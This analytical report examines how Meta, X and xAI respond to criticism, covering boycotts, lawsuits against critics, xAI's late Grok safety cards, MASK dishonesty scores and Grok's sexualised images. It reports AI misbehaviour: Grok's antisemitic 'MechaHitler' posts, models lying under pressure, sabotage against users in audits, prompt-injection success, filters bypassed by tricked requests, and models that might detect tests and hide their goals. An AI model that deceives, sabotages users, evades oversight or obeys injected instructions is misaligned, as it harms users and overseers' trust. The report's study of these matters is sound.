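Politics explains the timing well. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison during the campaign, and when a reporter asked whether his threats had influenced the changes, Trump answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg called the election a cultural tipping point and said he would work with Trump against foreign governments that demanded censorship. Later in January, Meta paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that at a White House dinner that September, a microphone picked up Zuckerberg apologising to Trump for not knowing which investment figure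 Trump had wanted to hear.

But the change in attitude came before the election. Facebook had been apologising less since 2021, under a Democratic president. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee that the Biden administration had been wrong to pressure the company over Covid posts, and that he regretted not having been more outspoken about it. The Acquired interview followed in September, when no one knew who would win. Most likely, Zuckerberg already regretted much of what Meta had conceded after 2016 and was willing to reverse it, and Trump's victory made doing so both safe and useful. The new government would then explain the timing of the reversal and much of its content.

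### What the scandals cost

The table compares Meta's results in the quarter most relevant to each episode with its results a year later. The later figures in the last row are the third-quarter 2026 results that Meta and Veiga reported.

| Episode | Quarter | Revenue growth | Daily users | Later revenue growth | Later daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Q1 2018 | 49% | 1.45 billion | 26% | 1.56 billion |
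| FTC fine disclosed | Q1 2019 | 26% | 1.56 billion | 18% | 1.73 billion |
| Stop Hate for Profit | Q3 2020 | 22% | 1.82 billion | 35% | 1.93 billion |
| Haugen's documents | Q4 2021 | 20% | 1.93 billion | −4% | 2.00 billion |
| End of fact-checking | Q1 2025 | 16% | 3.43 billion | 26% | 3.64 billion |

The last row counts daily users of all Meta's apps, and the others count Facebook alone. People kept using Meta's apps in every case. Revenue fell only after Haugen's disclosures, and the shares lost more than half their value in the year after the first articles. Most of the decline probably had other causes. Apple had restricted the tracking that Meta's advertising relied on, TikTok was taking users' time, and Zuckerberg was spending billions on virtual reality.

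However, a year may be too short to measure the financial cost. After the 2021 articles, state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on children. The $18 billion settlement of August 2026 concerned the same subject and was more than three times the FTC fine. An executive who decided in 2020 that critics could do little harm would have had good evidence, but would have badly underestimated the eventual cost.

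### Where Meta had a case

Some of the charges against Meta were exaggerated. Cambridge Analytica boasted that its psychological profiles could sway voters, and many critics believed it. The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported in 2020 after a three-year investigation that the firm and its parent had mostly used familiar methods and commonly available technology. Some of their staff doubted that the results were reliable. There is no good evidence that the firm decided the 2016 election. But the FTC's case was about deceiving users over their data, and it didn't depend on whether Cambridge Analytica had changed any votes.

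On polarisation, Meta can cite large experiments that academics ran with it around the 2020 US election. In one, people whose feeds researchers altered ended up no more or less polarised than other users, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. Clegg said the findings added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Just Security called that argument misleading. The experiments changed people's feeds for only about three months, so they cannot show how more than a decade of Facebook had affected the country. They are still evidence against the confident claim that its algorithm was making Americans more polarised.

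If critics were partly wrong before, Zuckerberg has some reason to doubt later critics. But he could wrongly extend that doubt to different people making a different kind of claim.

### Survival or better defences

After 2016 Meta did much that an indifferent company would not have done. It hired moderators, enlarged its policy teams and published regular transparency reports. It also set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders who rule on difficult moderation decisions, and by September 2024 had given it $280 million, according to Newton. In 2021 the board publicly criticised Facebook for being "not fully forthcoming" about a programme that treated prominent users more leniently, and the company promised to give the board more context.

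Meta is also a partial example of a company dropping such structures, a change McDonnell and her co-authors had no chance to study. It kept the Oversight Board but ended US fact-checking and closed CrowdTangle, both of which had let outsiders find problems with its platforms.

Meta's leaders seem to have become wary of producing evidence that critics could use. In September 2021, while The Wall Street Journal was publishing Meta's research, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop studying mental health harms to its users, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). 9to5Mac reports that he believed Meta "faced more criticism" than Apple over child abuse images because Meta reported more of them. The company said publicly that it would continue its research.

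This worry is almost the opposite of inoculation, because it comes from expecting criticism to hurt, but it could affect safety researchers in much the same way. They mostly ask developers to look for dangers in their models and publish what they find, and Zuckerberg had seen his own company's research used against it.

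## The advertiser boycotts of Twitter and X

Facebook's revenue kept growing through the 2020 boycott. After Musk bought Twitter, however, its advertising revenue fell, and by 2023 it was about half what it had been in 2021. Musk first tried to reassure advertisers, then insulted them and later sued them.

### The first departures

Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022. That day he published a letter promising advertisers that Twitter would not become a "free-for-all hellscape". General Motors suspended its advertising almost immediately, and General Mills, Audi, Volkswagen and Pfizer soon did the same while they waited to see how he would moderate the platform.

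Events at Twitter that November did not reassure advertisers. On 4 November Musk dismissed about half the staff. The following week Twitter began selling the blue tick, which had until then marked verified accounts, to anyone who paid $8 a month. Someone bought one for an account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free.

On the day of the layoffs, eight days after he took over Twitter, Musk blamed activist groups for a "massive drop in revenue" and complained that the company had done everything it could to appease them. The complaint resembles Zuckerberg's view that accepting blame only encourages critics, which Zuckerberg took years to reach. Musk did not give up on advertisers altogether, and in 2023 he hired Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising sales at NBCUniversal, as chief executive.

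### November 2023 and the DealBook interview

In mid-November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory in a post on X. A day later Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the media, published screenshots of large companies' adverts next to pro-Nazi posts. Disney, Apple, IBM, Comcast and Warner Bros. Discovery suspended their advertising, according to *New filings exposing Elon Musk's financials for X in the U.K.* (Lazarus, 2026). The two events came so close together that it is hard to tell which did more damage.

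Musk apologised for the post at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 29 November, calling it the "worst and dumbest" he had published. He then accused the advertisers that had left of trying to blackmail him with money, told them to "go f–k yourself", and singled out Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger.

In the same interview, Musk predicted that the boycott would kill the company and that the public would blame the advertisers. He took the threat seriously, so p in the decision rule was close to 1. Since he refused anyway, he must either have given the loss little weight or have gained something from refusing that he valued more. The setting suggests a defiance reward, since he delivered the insult on stage and the clip reached a far larger audience online.

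### What the departures cost

Musk took Twitter private before it had reported full-year results for 2022, so for more than three years outsiders had to rely mainly on estimates. SpaceX published audited figures for 2023 to 2025 as part of its 2026 stock market listing.

| Period | Advertising revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion | Twitter's reported results |
| Second quarter of 2022 | $1.08 billion | Twitter's last quarterly report |
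| 2023 | $2.32 billion | SpaceX's prospectus |
| 2024 | $1.73 billion | SpaceX's prospectus |
| 2025 | $1.84 billion | SpaceX's prospectus |
| First half of 2026 | $0.71 billion | SpaceX's quarterly report |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its revised prospectus. MediaPost gives the figure for 2021, and the two quarterly reports appear in Engadget's *We just got our first real look at how small X's ad business is* (2026) and Techdirt's *SpaceX's Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter's Ad Business*.

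Some of the earlier estimates were too high. In December 2023 Fortune (2023) reported an expected $2.5 billion for the year, about 8% above the figure in the later filing. Lazarus cites an estimate of about $2 billion for 2024, which was 16% too high. The market research firm WARC estimated in 2024 that X would miss out on $5.9 billion over 2023 and 2024, according to Marketing Magazine's *X's Ad Revenue Could Miss Out on US$5.9bn in Lost Opportunities*. WARC assumed that Twitter would otherwise have kept up its earlier growth relative to other social media.

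X's own accounts support the view that advertisers left over its conduct. SpaceX attributes the 2024 decline to "the loss of advertising partners". Fortune (2025) reported that X's revenue in Britain fell from £205.3 million in 2022 to £69.1 million in 2023, and by a further 58% in 2024. Lazarus reports that the British subsidiary told regulators that large brands had cut spending because of "concerns about brand safety, reputation and/or content moderation", while X was telling an American court that advertisers had conspired against it.

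Advertising revenue recovered modestly in 2025 but fell again in the first half of 2026, when it was 18% lower than a year earlier. SpaceX blames a rebuild of its advertising system, although its finance chief credited the same rebuild for a small rise in the second quarter. Both could be true if the rebuild disrupted sales before helping them. But second-quarter revenue was still 14% lower than a year earlier, and government action over sexualised images made with Grok may also have kept brands away.

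### Suing the critics

In July 2023, before the DealBook interview, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused CCDH of breaking the terms of service by scraping (collecting data automatically) and of violating a federal computer fraud law. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

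Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH in March 2024 under a California law that protects speech on public issues from meritless suits. He wrote that X had sued "in order to punish CCDH for CCDH publications that criticized X Corp.", and perhaps to deter others, according to Fortune (2024). X appealed, arguing that the case concerned data security, as MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* reports. The suit took up CCDH's time and required legal work, but the group kept publishing criticism of X.

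Media Matters has had a harder time than CCDH. X sued Media Matters in Texas in November 2023, days after the group published the screenshots. X did not deny that the adverts had appeared beside extremist posts. It alleged that Media Matters had set up an account that followed only extremists and large brands, refreshed the feed until adverts appeared beside extremist posts, and misled readers about how often this happened. This complaint is more serious than the one against CCDH, because a rare pairing would be weak evidence of what ordinary users or advertisers should expect.

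No court has yet decided whether the claim is right. In April 2026 a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). By then Media Matters had been defending itself for more than two years. In May 2024 it laid off at least a dozen people, and its president linked the layoffs to its legal battles.

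The FTC also demanded documents from Media Matters about the advertising boycott. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that the demand violated the First Amendment, Social Media Today reports. The FTC appealed but settled in 2026. According to The National Memo, a partisan outlet sympathetic to Media Matters, the agency promised never to reissue the demand and confirmed that the group was not a target.

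X's suit against advertisers had the largest effect. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), set common standards for content that brands might want to avoid. X announced in July 2024 that it had rejoined GARM. A month later it sued the WFA and several GARM members, including Unilever, Mars and CVS Health, alleging that they had organised an illegal boycott that cost it billions of dollars. "We tried peace for two years, now it is war," Musk wrote, though he had insulted advertisers in the DealBook interview during that period.

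Two days after X filed the suit, GARM announced that it was halting its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). X added Nestlé, Lego, Shell and other companies to the case in February 2025. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed it in March 2026. She held that even if X had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, it had not shown the kind of harm antitrust law addresses (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*).

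Although X lost in court, it still got much of what it wanted. It settled with the WFA in July 2026 while the case was on appeal, and the WFA agreed not to revive GARM or start anything similar, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*. GARM, which X blamed for the boycott, had by then been closed for almost two years. Neither side disclosed any other terms.

### Why some advertisers returned

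In November 2024, shortly after Trump's election victory, Fortune (2024) named IBM, Comcast and Disney among the companies reportedly returning to X, and suggested that Musk's closeness to the president-elect might be one reason. Musk thanked the brands and credited Yaccarino with restoring their confidence in X's brand safety. The advertisers explained little in public. Unilever settled with X on undisclosed terms.

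In January 2026 X's head of advertising claimed that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned and that some were spending more than before Musk took over, according to Engadget. But X's advertising revenue in 2025 was 41% of the 2021 figure. If the claim was accurate, many of the top advertisers must have been spending much less than before, or X must have lost much of its revenue from smaller ones.

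Government pressure gave companies a reason to return to X unrelated to brand safety. The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee concluded in 2024 that GARM and its members had organised boycotts, according to AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up* (2026). In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that it did not steer clients' money away from publishers for political reasons, unless a client asked it to. An advertiser could reasonably see a small budget for X as a way to reduce the risk of being sued or investigated.

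The suits may have discouraged other companies from advertising on X. Bruce Daisley, who once ran Twitter's European business, told Lazarus that X's approach was "mafia-like" and that marketers he had spoken to wanted nothing to do with the platform. X's revenue is consistent with both reactions, since a company can buy a few adverts to avoid trouble and spend the rest of its advertising budget elsewhere.

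### Automatic replies to journalists

Musk also stopped answering most of the press. In March 2023 he announced that Twitter's press address would reply to every message with a poo emoji. X later replaced the emoji with a message that it was busy and that reporters should check back later. xAI has replied "Legacy Media Lies" to press inquiries, including journalists' questions in January 2026 about Grok's images.

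If the company merely discounted criticism, it could leave the emails unanswered. The insults suggest that Musk also enjoys defying the press or expects his followers to enjoy it, and news outlets spread the insults for free by printing them. But an automatic reply is sent before anyone reads the question, so it does not show that the company considered and rejected a particular complaint. The company has also not always replied with insults. When X's lenders were selling its debt in 2025, a representative simply declined to comment to Fortune.

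### Twitter before Musk

Twitter's earlier managers had usually made concessions to critics, though often slowly. In 2015 Dick Costolo, then chief executive, told staff in a leaked memo that Twitter had been bad at dealing with abuse for years and that he was to blame. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about the contents of a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Within two days Costolo's successor, Jack Dorsey, said that blocking the links was wrong, and the company changed its policy. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the FTC accused it of targeting adverts with phone numbers that people had provided for security.

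Twitter did resist Trump, banning him in January 2021 after the attack on the Capitol. He sued, and a judge dismissed his case in May 2022. CNN (2025) reported that X settled in February 2025, while his appeal was pending. By then Musk owned the company, had reinstated Trump's account and had become his powerful ally. X conceded to Trump in a case that its earlier managers had been winning, the same month it added more advertisers to its boycott suit.

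This record contains no evidence that years of scandal had hardened Twitter's management. Musk also dismissed its top executives the day he took over, so the company lost whatever they had learned.

### What Musk could have learned

Defying advertisers was expensive, but Musk could afford it. X's annual advertising revenue was about $2.7 billion lower in 2025 than in 2021. A listed company with dispersed shareholders might have replaced its chief executive over a loss of that size. Musk had said the boycott would kill the company, but he cut thousands of jobs, sold more subscriptions and eventually folded X into his other businesses. By the second quarter of 2026, advertising made up only about 5% of SpaceX's revenue.

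He could also have learned to make criticism expensive by suing critics. Lawsuits that frighten critics lower p in the decision rule by changing what critics do, not only what the company expects them to do. Suppose ten organisations might each publicise a problem, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a loss of 100. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If lawsuits silence five of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%. Ignoring legal bills, a company that would have to spend 10 on a change should make it in the first case and refuse in the second.

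Musk may not have needed these lessons. If he learned them, he did so in about three years as a new owner, so X does not fit the pattern of one management hardening over a decade. He had also behaved this way in 2018, when, days after settling with the Securities and Exchange Commission over his posts about Tesla, he mocked it online as the "Shortseller Enrichment Commission". In 2023 he abandoned the Twitter name, and SpaceX's accounts for that year include a write-down of almost $3.8 billion, mostly on the brand. This suggests that he probably gave financial losses less weight than most executives would, even before the second advertiser exodus.

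If losing more than half of X's advertising revenue did not make Musk back down, a complaint about a missing safety report is unlikely to do so by itself.

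## The release of Grok 4 without a safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had published antisemitic posts on X. The company apologised for the posts within the week. Researchers at two rival developers also criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, and it took six weeks to publish one.

### July 2025

On 8 July the Grok account on X praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised "for the horrific behavior many experienced". It blamed an update to the software around the model, not the model itself. The update had been live for 16 hours.

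Musk unveiled Grok 4 late on 9 July. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), his livestream promoted its benchmark scores and showed it predicting the winner of baseball's World Series. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had published no safety tests for Grok 4 or for earlier versions. Problems soon appeared. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI publicly explained both faults and changed the model's instructions.

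Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless". He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed or would be released.

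Both critics worked for competitors, and Barak said he had hesitated to comment for that reason. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready. But xAI fell short of the commitments it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments.

Sensitisation predicts the contrast between the two responses. xAI apologised for the offensive posts on X, a familiar kind of problem, and changed its software within days, but it did not answer the newer complaint about a missing safety document. However, the posts also received far more press coverage, and King's research on boycotts would predict a faster response for that reason alone.

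xAI's silence about the card also counts against a defiance reward, which requires an audience. The silence is more consistent with discounting, or with a shortage of people to write the card, since xAI had only a few safety staff. The company also had some reason to expect little harm. On 14 July, six days after the antisemitic posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

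### What xAI published in August

On 20 August xAI published a risk management framework and a model card for Grok 4. The framework was late too, as xAI had released a draft in February and promised an updated version within three months.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) answered some of Marks's questions. It reports that the model scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Human experts score 22.1%. xAI called biology the "area of highest concern" and added filters to block requests related to biological and chemical weapons. The test results therefore warranted extra safeguards, as Marks had suspected they might.

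xAI judged that Grok 4 posed a low risk "with these mitigations", which raises the question of when it introduced them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI developers' safety practices, wrote that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch. He also reported that a direct request for instructions for making a nerve agent still worked about a week after the card appeared, though it failed soon afterwards. If he is right, xAI offered the model for weeks without working versions of the protections that its own risk assessment relied on.

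Some people defended xAI by arguing that refusing such requests achieves little, since a recipe alone doesn't give someone a chemist's skills. That argument is reasonable for a single answer, but it doesn't help xAI much, because the company itself cited safeguards as its reason for considering the model safe.

xAI also wrote in the card that third-party tests had found Grok 4 less capable of hacking than a human professional, a claim readers could not check. It first named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester. Within two days it removed the name but kept the claim and left the card's date unchanged.

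### The MASK threshold

In its August framework, xAI (2025) used the MASK test to judge loss-of-control risk and set a dishonesty rate limit of 1 in 2. Hendrycks co-wrote the test, which may help explain why xAI chose it.

Each of the test's 1,000 questions involves three steps. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same thing neutrally, to find out what the model believes. Finally, a grader compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is

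dishonesty rate = questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief / all questions

A model that lies on 499 of the 1,000 questions therefore passes. It does not have to answer the other 501 honestly, because evasions, refusals and questions on which it has no stable belief also count as "not dishonest". Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%.

Stein-Perlman considered a 50% limit far too high, but he thought that meeting even a strict limit would show little about catastrophic risk. MASK mostly measures whether a model will say something false when its instructions push it to. The main worry about loss of control is a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them. Such a model could still answer MASK's questions honestly. It might also recognise the test and behave accordingly, a problem that xAI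 acknowledged in the framework. If xAI trained its models specifically to score well on MASK, the score would be even weaker evidence.

xAI has a reasonable defence. Most stories about AI escaping control assume that the model is good at hacking, and xAI tested for that separately. Stein-Perlman himself thought that the risk from misaligned models was still very small in 2025, because they lacked dangerous capabilities. He also thought that no existing benchmark could provide much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, so xAI could not simply have picked a better one. A weak public threshold at least lets outsiders see when a company breaks it.

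This is a better defense of releasing Grok 4 than of the threshold. xAI did not limit the rule to weak models, so a much more capable system could have passed the same test with the same score. But the argument that outsiders could check a public number proved correct almost immediately.

### Breaking the threshold

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the programming model. xAI said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The framework contained no exception for coding models, and xAI did not mention in the card that the score was over the framework's limit.

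The next month Grok 4 Fast scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that an instruction to answer truthfully and correct false information cut these rates to 21% and 54%. xAI left the instruction out of its own deployed prompt and recommended that developers add it where truthfulness mattered most. Yet a month earlier it had written in the framework that it directly instructed its models not to deceive users.

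A short instruction takes very little effort to add, so the decision rule would predict a concession even if xAI expected little harm from criticism. The company may have worried that the instruction would interfere with customers' uses, such as role-play. It may also not have regarded the threshold as binding. Defiance is a poor explanation, since xAI published the scores in a technical document and did not draw attention to them.

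Grok 4.1 passed in November, with 49% and 46%. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) exposed a weakness in the company's other threshold, which limits answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions to 1 in 20. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and 20% of those that included text designed to trick it, though the model itself might have refused some of the requests the filter missed. The framework did not specify whether the limit applied to requests designed to trick the filter.

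xAI admitted in the same card that its earlier tests of harmful requests had used only the English prompts by mistake. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of them, where earlier cards had reported almost none. xAI could have kept quiet about the mistake, and few outsiders would have been able to discover it.

### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6

The table lists the cards in order. Where a card has two MASK scores, the first is for the version that reasons before answering.

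| Model | Launch | Card dated | Pages | MASK dishonesty | Other main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | About 8 | 43% | Refusals, biology, chemistry, hacking, political bias |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 6 | 71.9% | Refusals, biology, chemistry, hacking |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 7 | 47%, 63% | Same as Grok 4 |
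| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 6 | 49%, 46% | Refusals, input filters, biology, chemistry, hacking |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 (developers) | 7 April 2026 | 8 | 27% (modified test) | Alignment audit, refusals, biology, chemistry, hacking |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 22 | 0.67% (new grading) | Coding, office work, hacking, biology, jailbreaks |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Over 40 | 1.90% (new grading) | Same as Grok 4.5, plus engineering |

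xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came closest to what safety researchers had asked for. It has a section on loss of control and an automated alignment audit, in which another AI system creates scenarios meant to make the model misbehave. xAI adapted its audit tool from Petri, which Anthropic researchers had developed. In scenarios designed to test for sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of cases, compared with 23% for Grok 4. Outside testers also examined an early version for deception and scheming, but xAI did not name them or publish their findings.

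Some of the card's results were unflattering. Attackers who hid instructions in the material Grok 4.20 was working on succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. When its operator's instructions encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32% of audit scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate. A company that wanted a card only for show would probably have left these numbers out. But the card was late, dated four weeks after the model's release to developers on 10 March, according to AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*.

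Grok 4.5's model card was also late, but by less than Grok 4's. Axios covered the launch on 8 July, and *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that there was no model card. That seems to have been correct at the time, since the card is dated six days after the launch. Anyone who still repeats the claim without mentioning the later card is wrong.

SpaceXAI says the primary purpose of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is to detail the model's capabilities. About ten of the card's 22 pages cover coding, office work, AI research and search, and about eight cover safety. It has no alignment audit and no section on loss of control. On 20 July, SpaceXAI issued a longer version that added tests of engineering ability and corrected some of its rivals' scores.

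The dishonesty rate fell below 1%, apparently mostly because SpaceXAI changed the grading. Its new version of MASK does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, such as the zoo's marketing assistant. This correction is sensible, but SpaceXAI did not regrade Grok 4, so no one can tell from the cards how much more honest its models have become. SpaceXAI also now treats the result as an indicator rather than a pass-or-fail test.

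SpaceXAI also changed how it described biology results. In 2025, a score of 60% on the virology test was part of the evidence for its highest concern. In July 2026, it said Grok 4.5, which scored 65.5%, had "solid but sub-threshold" knowledge, but it did not state the threshold. The scores are not strictly comparable because the 2025 test left out questions with images, but it is hard to see why similar results should cause so much less concern.

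SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the release of Grok 4.6 to 12 August, the same day as its model card. Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected several results, including the MASK score, which became 1.90%, nearly three times that of Grok 4.5. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the model falls below the biology and chemistry thresholds in the company's framework, but the public framework no longer contained any by then.

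### Three versions of the framework

xAI revised its framework lightly in December 2025 and rewrote most of it in June 2026.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Scale of catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
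| MASK limit | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | None |
| Limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | None |
| Security against theft | Non-state attackers | Non-state attackers | Also insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
| Staff who report breaches | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation | No promise about retaliation |

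In the December version of its safety policy, xAI adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophe. It also added a promise to review risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using a model extensively inside the company. Stein-Perlman had criticised the August version for ignoring internal use, but SB 53 also requires large developers to address it.

The June version is stricter in some ways. xAI (2026) committed to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to releasing a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. In 2025 it had allowed itself to release a model if the benefits outweighed the risks shown by a benchmark. But the new version mentions thresholds and risk tiers without specifying them, so outsiders can no longer catch the company breaking its limits, as they did in August 2025.

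The missing promise about retaliation matters because Devin Kim alleges in a 2026 lawsuit that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. If that is true, and his concerns were about the framework, xAI broke its promise. The new wording does not show that the lawsuit led xAI to drop the promise. SB 53 gives some employees legal protection against retaliation, whatever a company puts in its framework.

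### Why the documents changed

The strongest evidence that researchers' criticism influenced xAI is the documents it published in August 2025, about five weeks after Barak and Marks spoke out. But xAI had another reason to publish them. On 31 July it had said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply two days later. xAI noted in the Grok 4 model card that its results covered the versions available to customers "including in the EU". Criticism may have led xAI to publish the card sooner, but the company would probably have needed to write something similar anyway.

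Critics may also have influenced the Grok 4.20 card, which included an alignment audit. Stein-Perlman had called such audits a better approach than benchmarks, and no law specifically required xAI to run one. If the audit was a concession to critics, it didn't last, because the next two cards in the table don't include one.

SB 53, which was about to take effect, explains most of the December changes. It explains the timing of the cards less well, because it requires reports by launch and the cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 came out after launch. xAI may have published the required information elsewhere or decided that the law did not cover those releases.

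The EU had the clearest influence on the June framework, in which xAI cited the Code of Practice and took its four main risks from it. The framework took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the date set in the AI Act, as adopted, for the European Commission to begin fining developers of general-purpose models. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a type of document the act requires, names a representative in Estonia and gives the date Grok 4.6 entered the EU market. SpaceXAI has therefore complied with at least some transparency requirements, though it did not sign the code's transparency chapter.

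These laws may also help explain why the numerical limits disappeared. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own published framework, so exceeding a stated limit, as Grok Code Fast 1 did, could now break the law. SpaceX went public in June, which added the risk that shareholders would sue over broken promises. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer promises that outsiders can measure. The code allows developers to give regulators more detail than they publish, so SpaceXAI may have unpublished thresholds.

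xAI's turn to business customers best explains why its model cards grew so much longer, since most of the added pages help buyers compare Grok with rival models. Microsoft had also warned customers, in its catalogue entry for Grok 4, that its own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it sold directly. Such a warning from a distributor could cost xAI sales, unlike a post by an Anthropic researcher.

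SpaceXAI has since used safety results as advertising. TechDevNotes' *xAI Website* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the company published an outside evaluation by the biotechnology company LatchBio, in which Grok 4.6 led at detecting and refusing dangerous biology requests while remaining useful for routine work. In its post about the results, SpaceXAI called refusing legitimate biological work a risk "equally serious" to helping someone misuse biology. Laboratories that might buy Grok would welcome that position, but many of the researchers who criticised Grok 4 would probably not.

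## Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly under the original pictures. Some of the people were children. X restricted the feature twice in January 2026, but by December it still faced open investigations in Britain and the EU and a growing number of American lawsuits.

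This harm was obvious, and making the images was a crime in some places. The episode therefore shows how the company behaves under much stronger pressure than AI safety researchers can apply alone.

### How many images Grok made

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that X sued in 2023. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million.

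The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes by the AI classifier could widen it.

The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days showed sexualised women. This figure leaves out men and children and covers a shorter period. The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of those showed women, according to Computer Weekly.

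These are counts of sexualised images, not victims. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some images may show imaginary people, or users who asked for pictures of themselves.

### Musk's jokes and X's warning

Musk at first joined in, posting a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini on 31 December and sharing an altered photograph of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's naked body on it. PhillyVoice reported that engagement with Grok on X had surged since the start of the year.

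Musk's jokes are weaker evidence of a defiance reward than his insult to advertisers at the DealBook Summit. He posted the bikini picture two days after the feature launched, and he was not answering a critic. He may have thought the pictures were harmless fun, though his posts did advertise the feature to his followers.

X's first official response was to warn that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. The warning did not change Grok itself.

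### What X changed, and when

The table pairs the main outside pressures with the company's responses.

| Date | Outside pressure | Response by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
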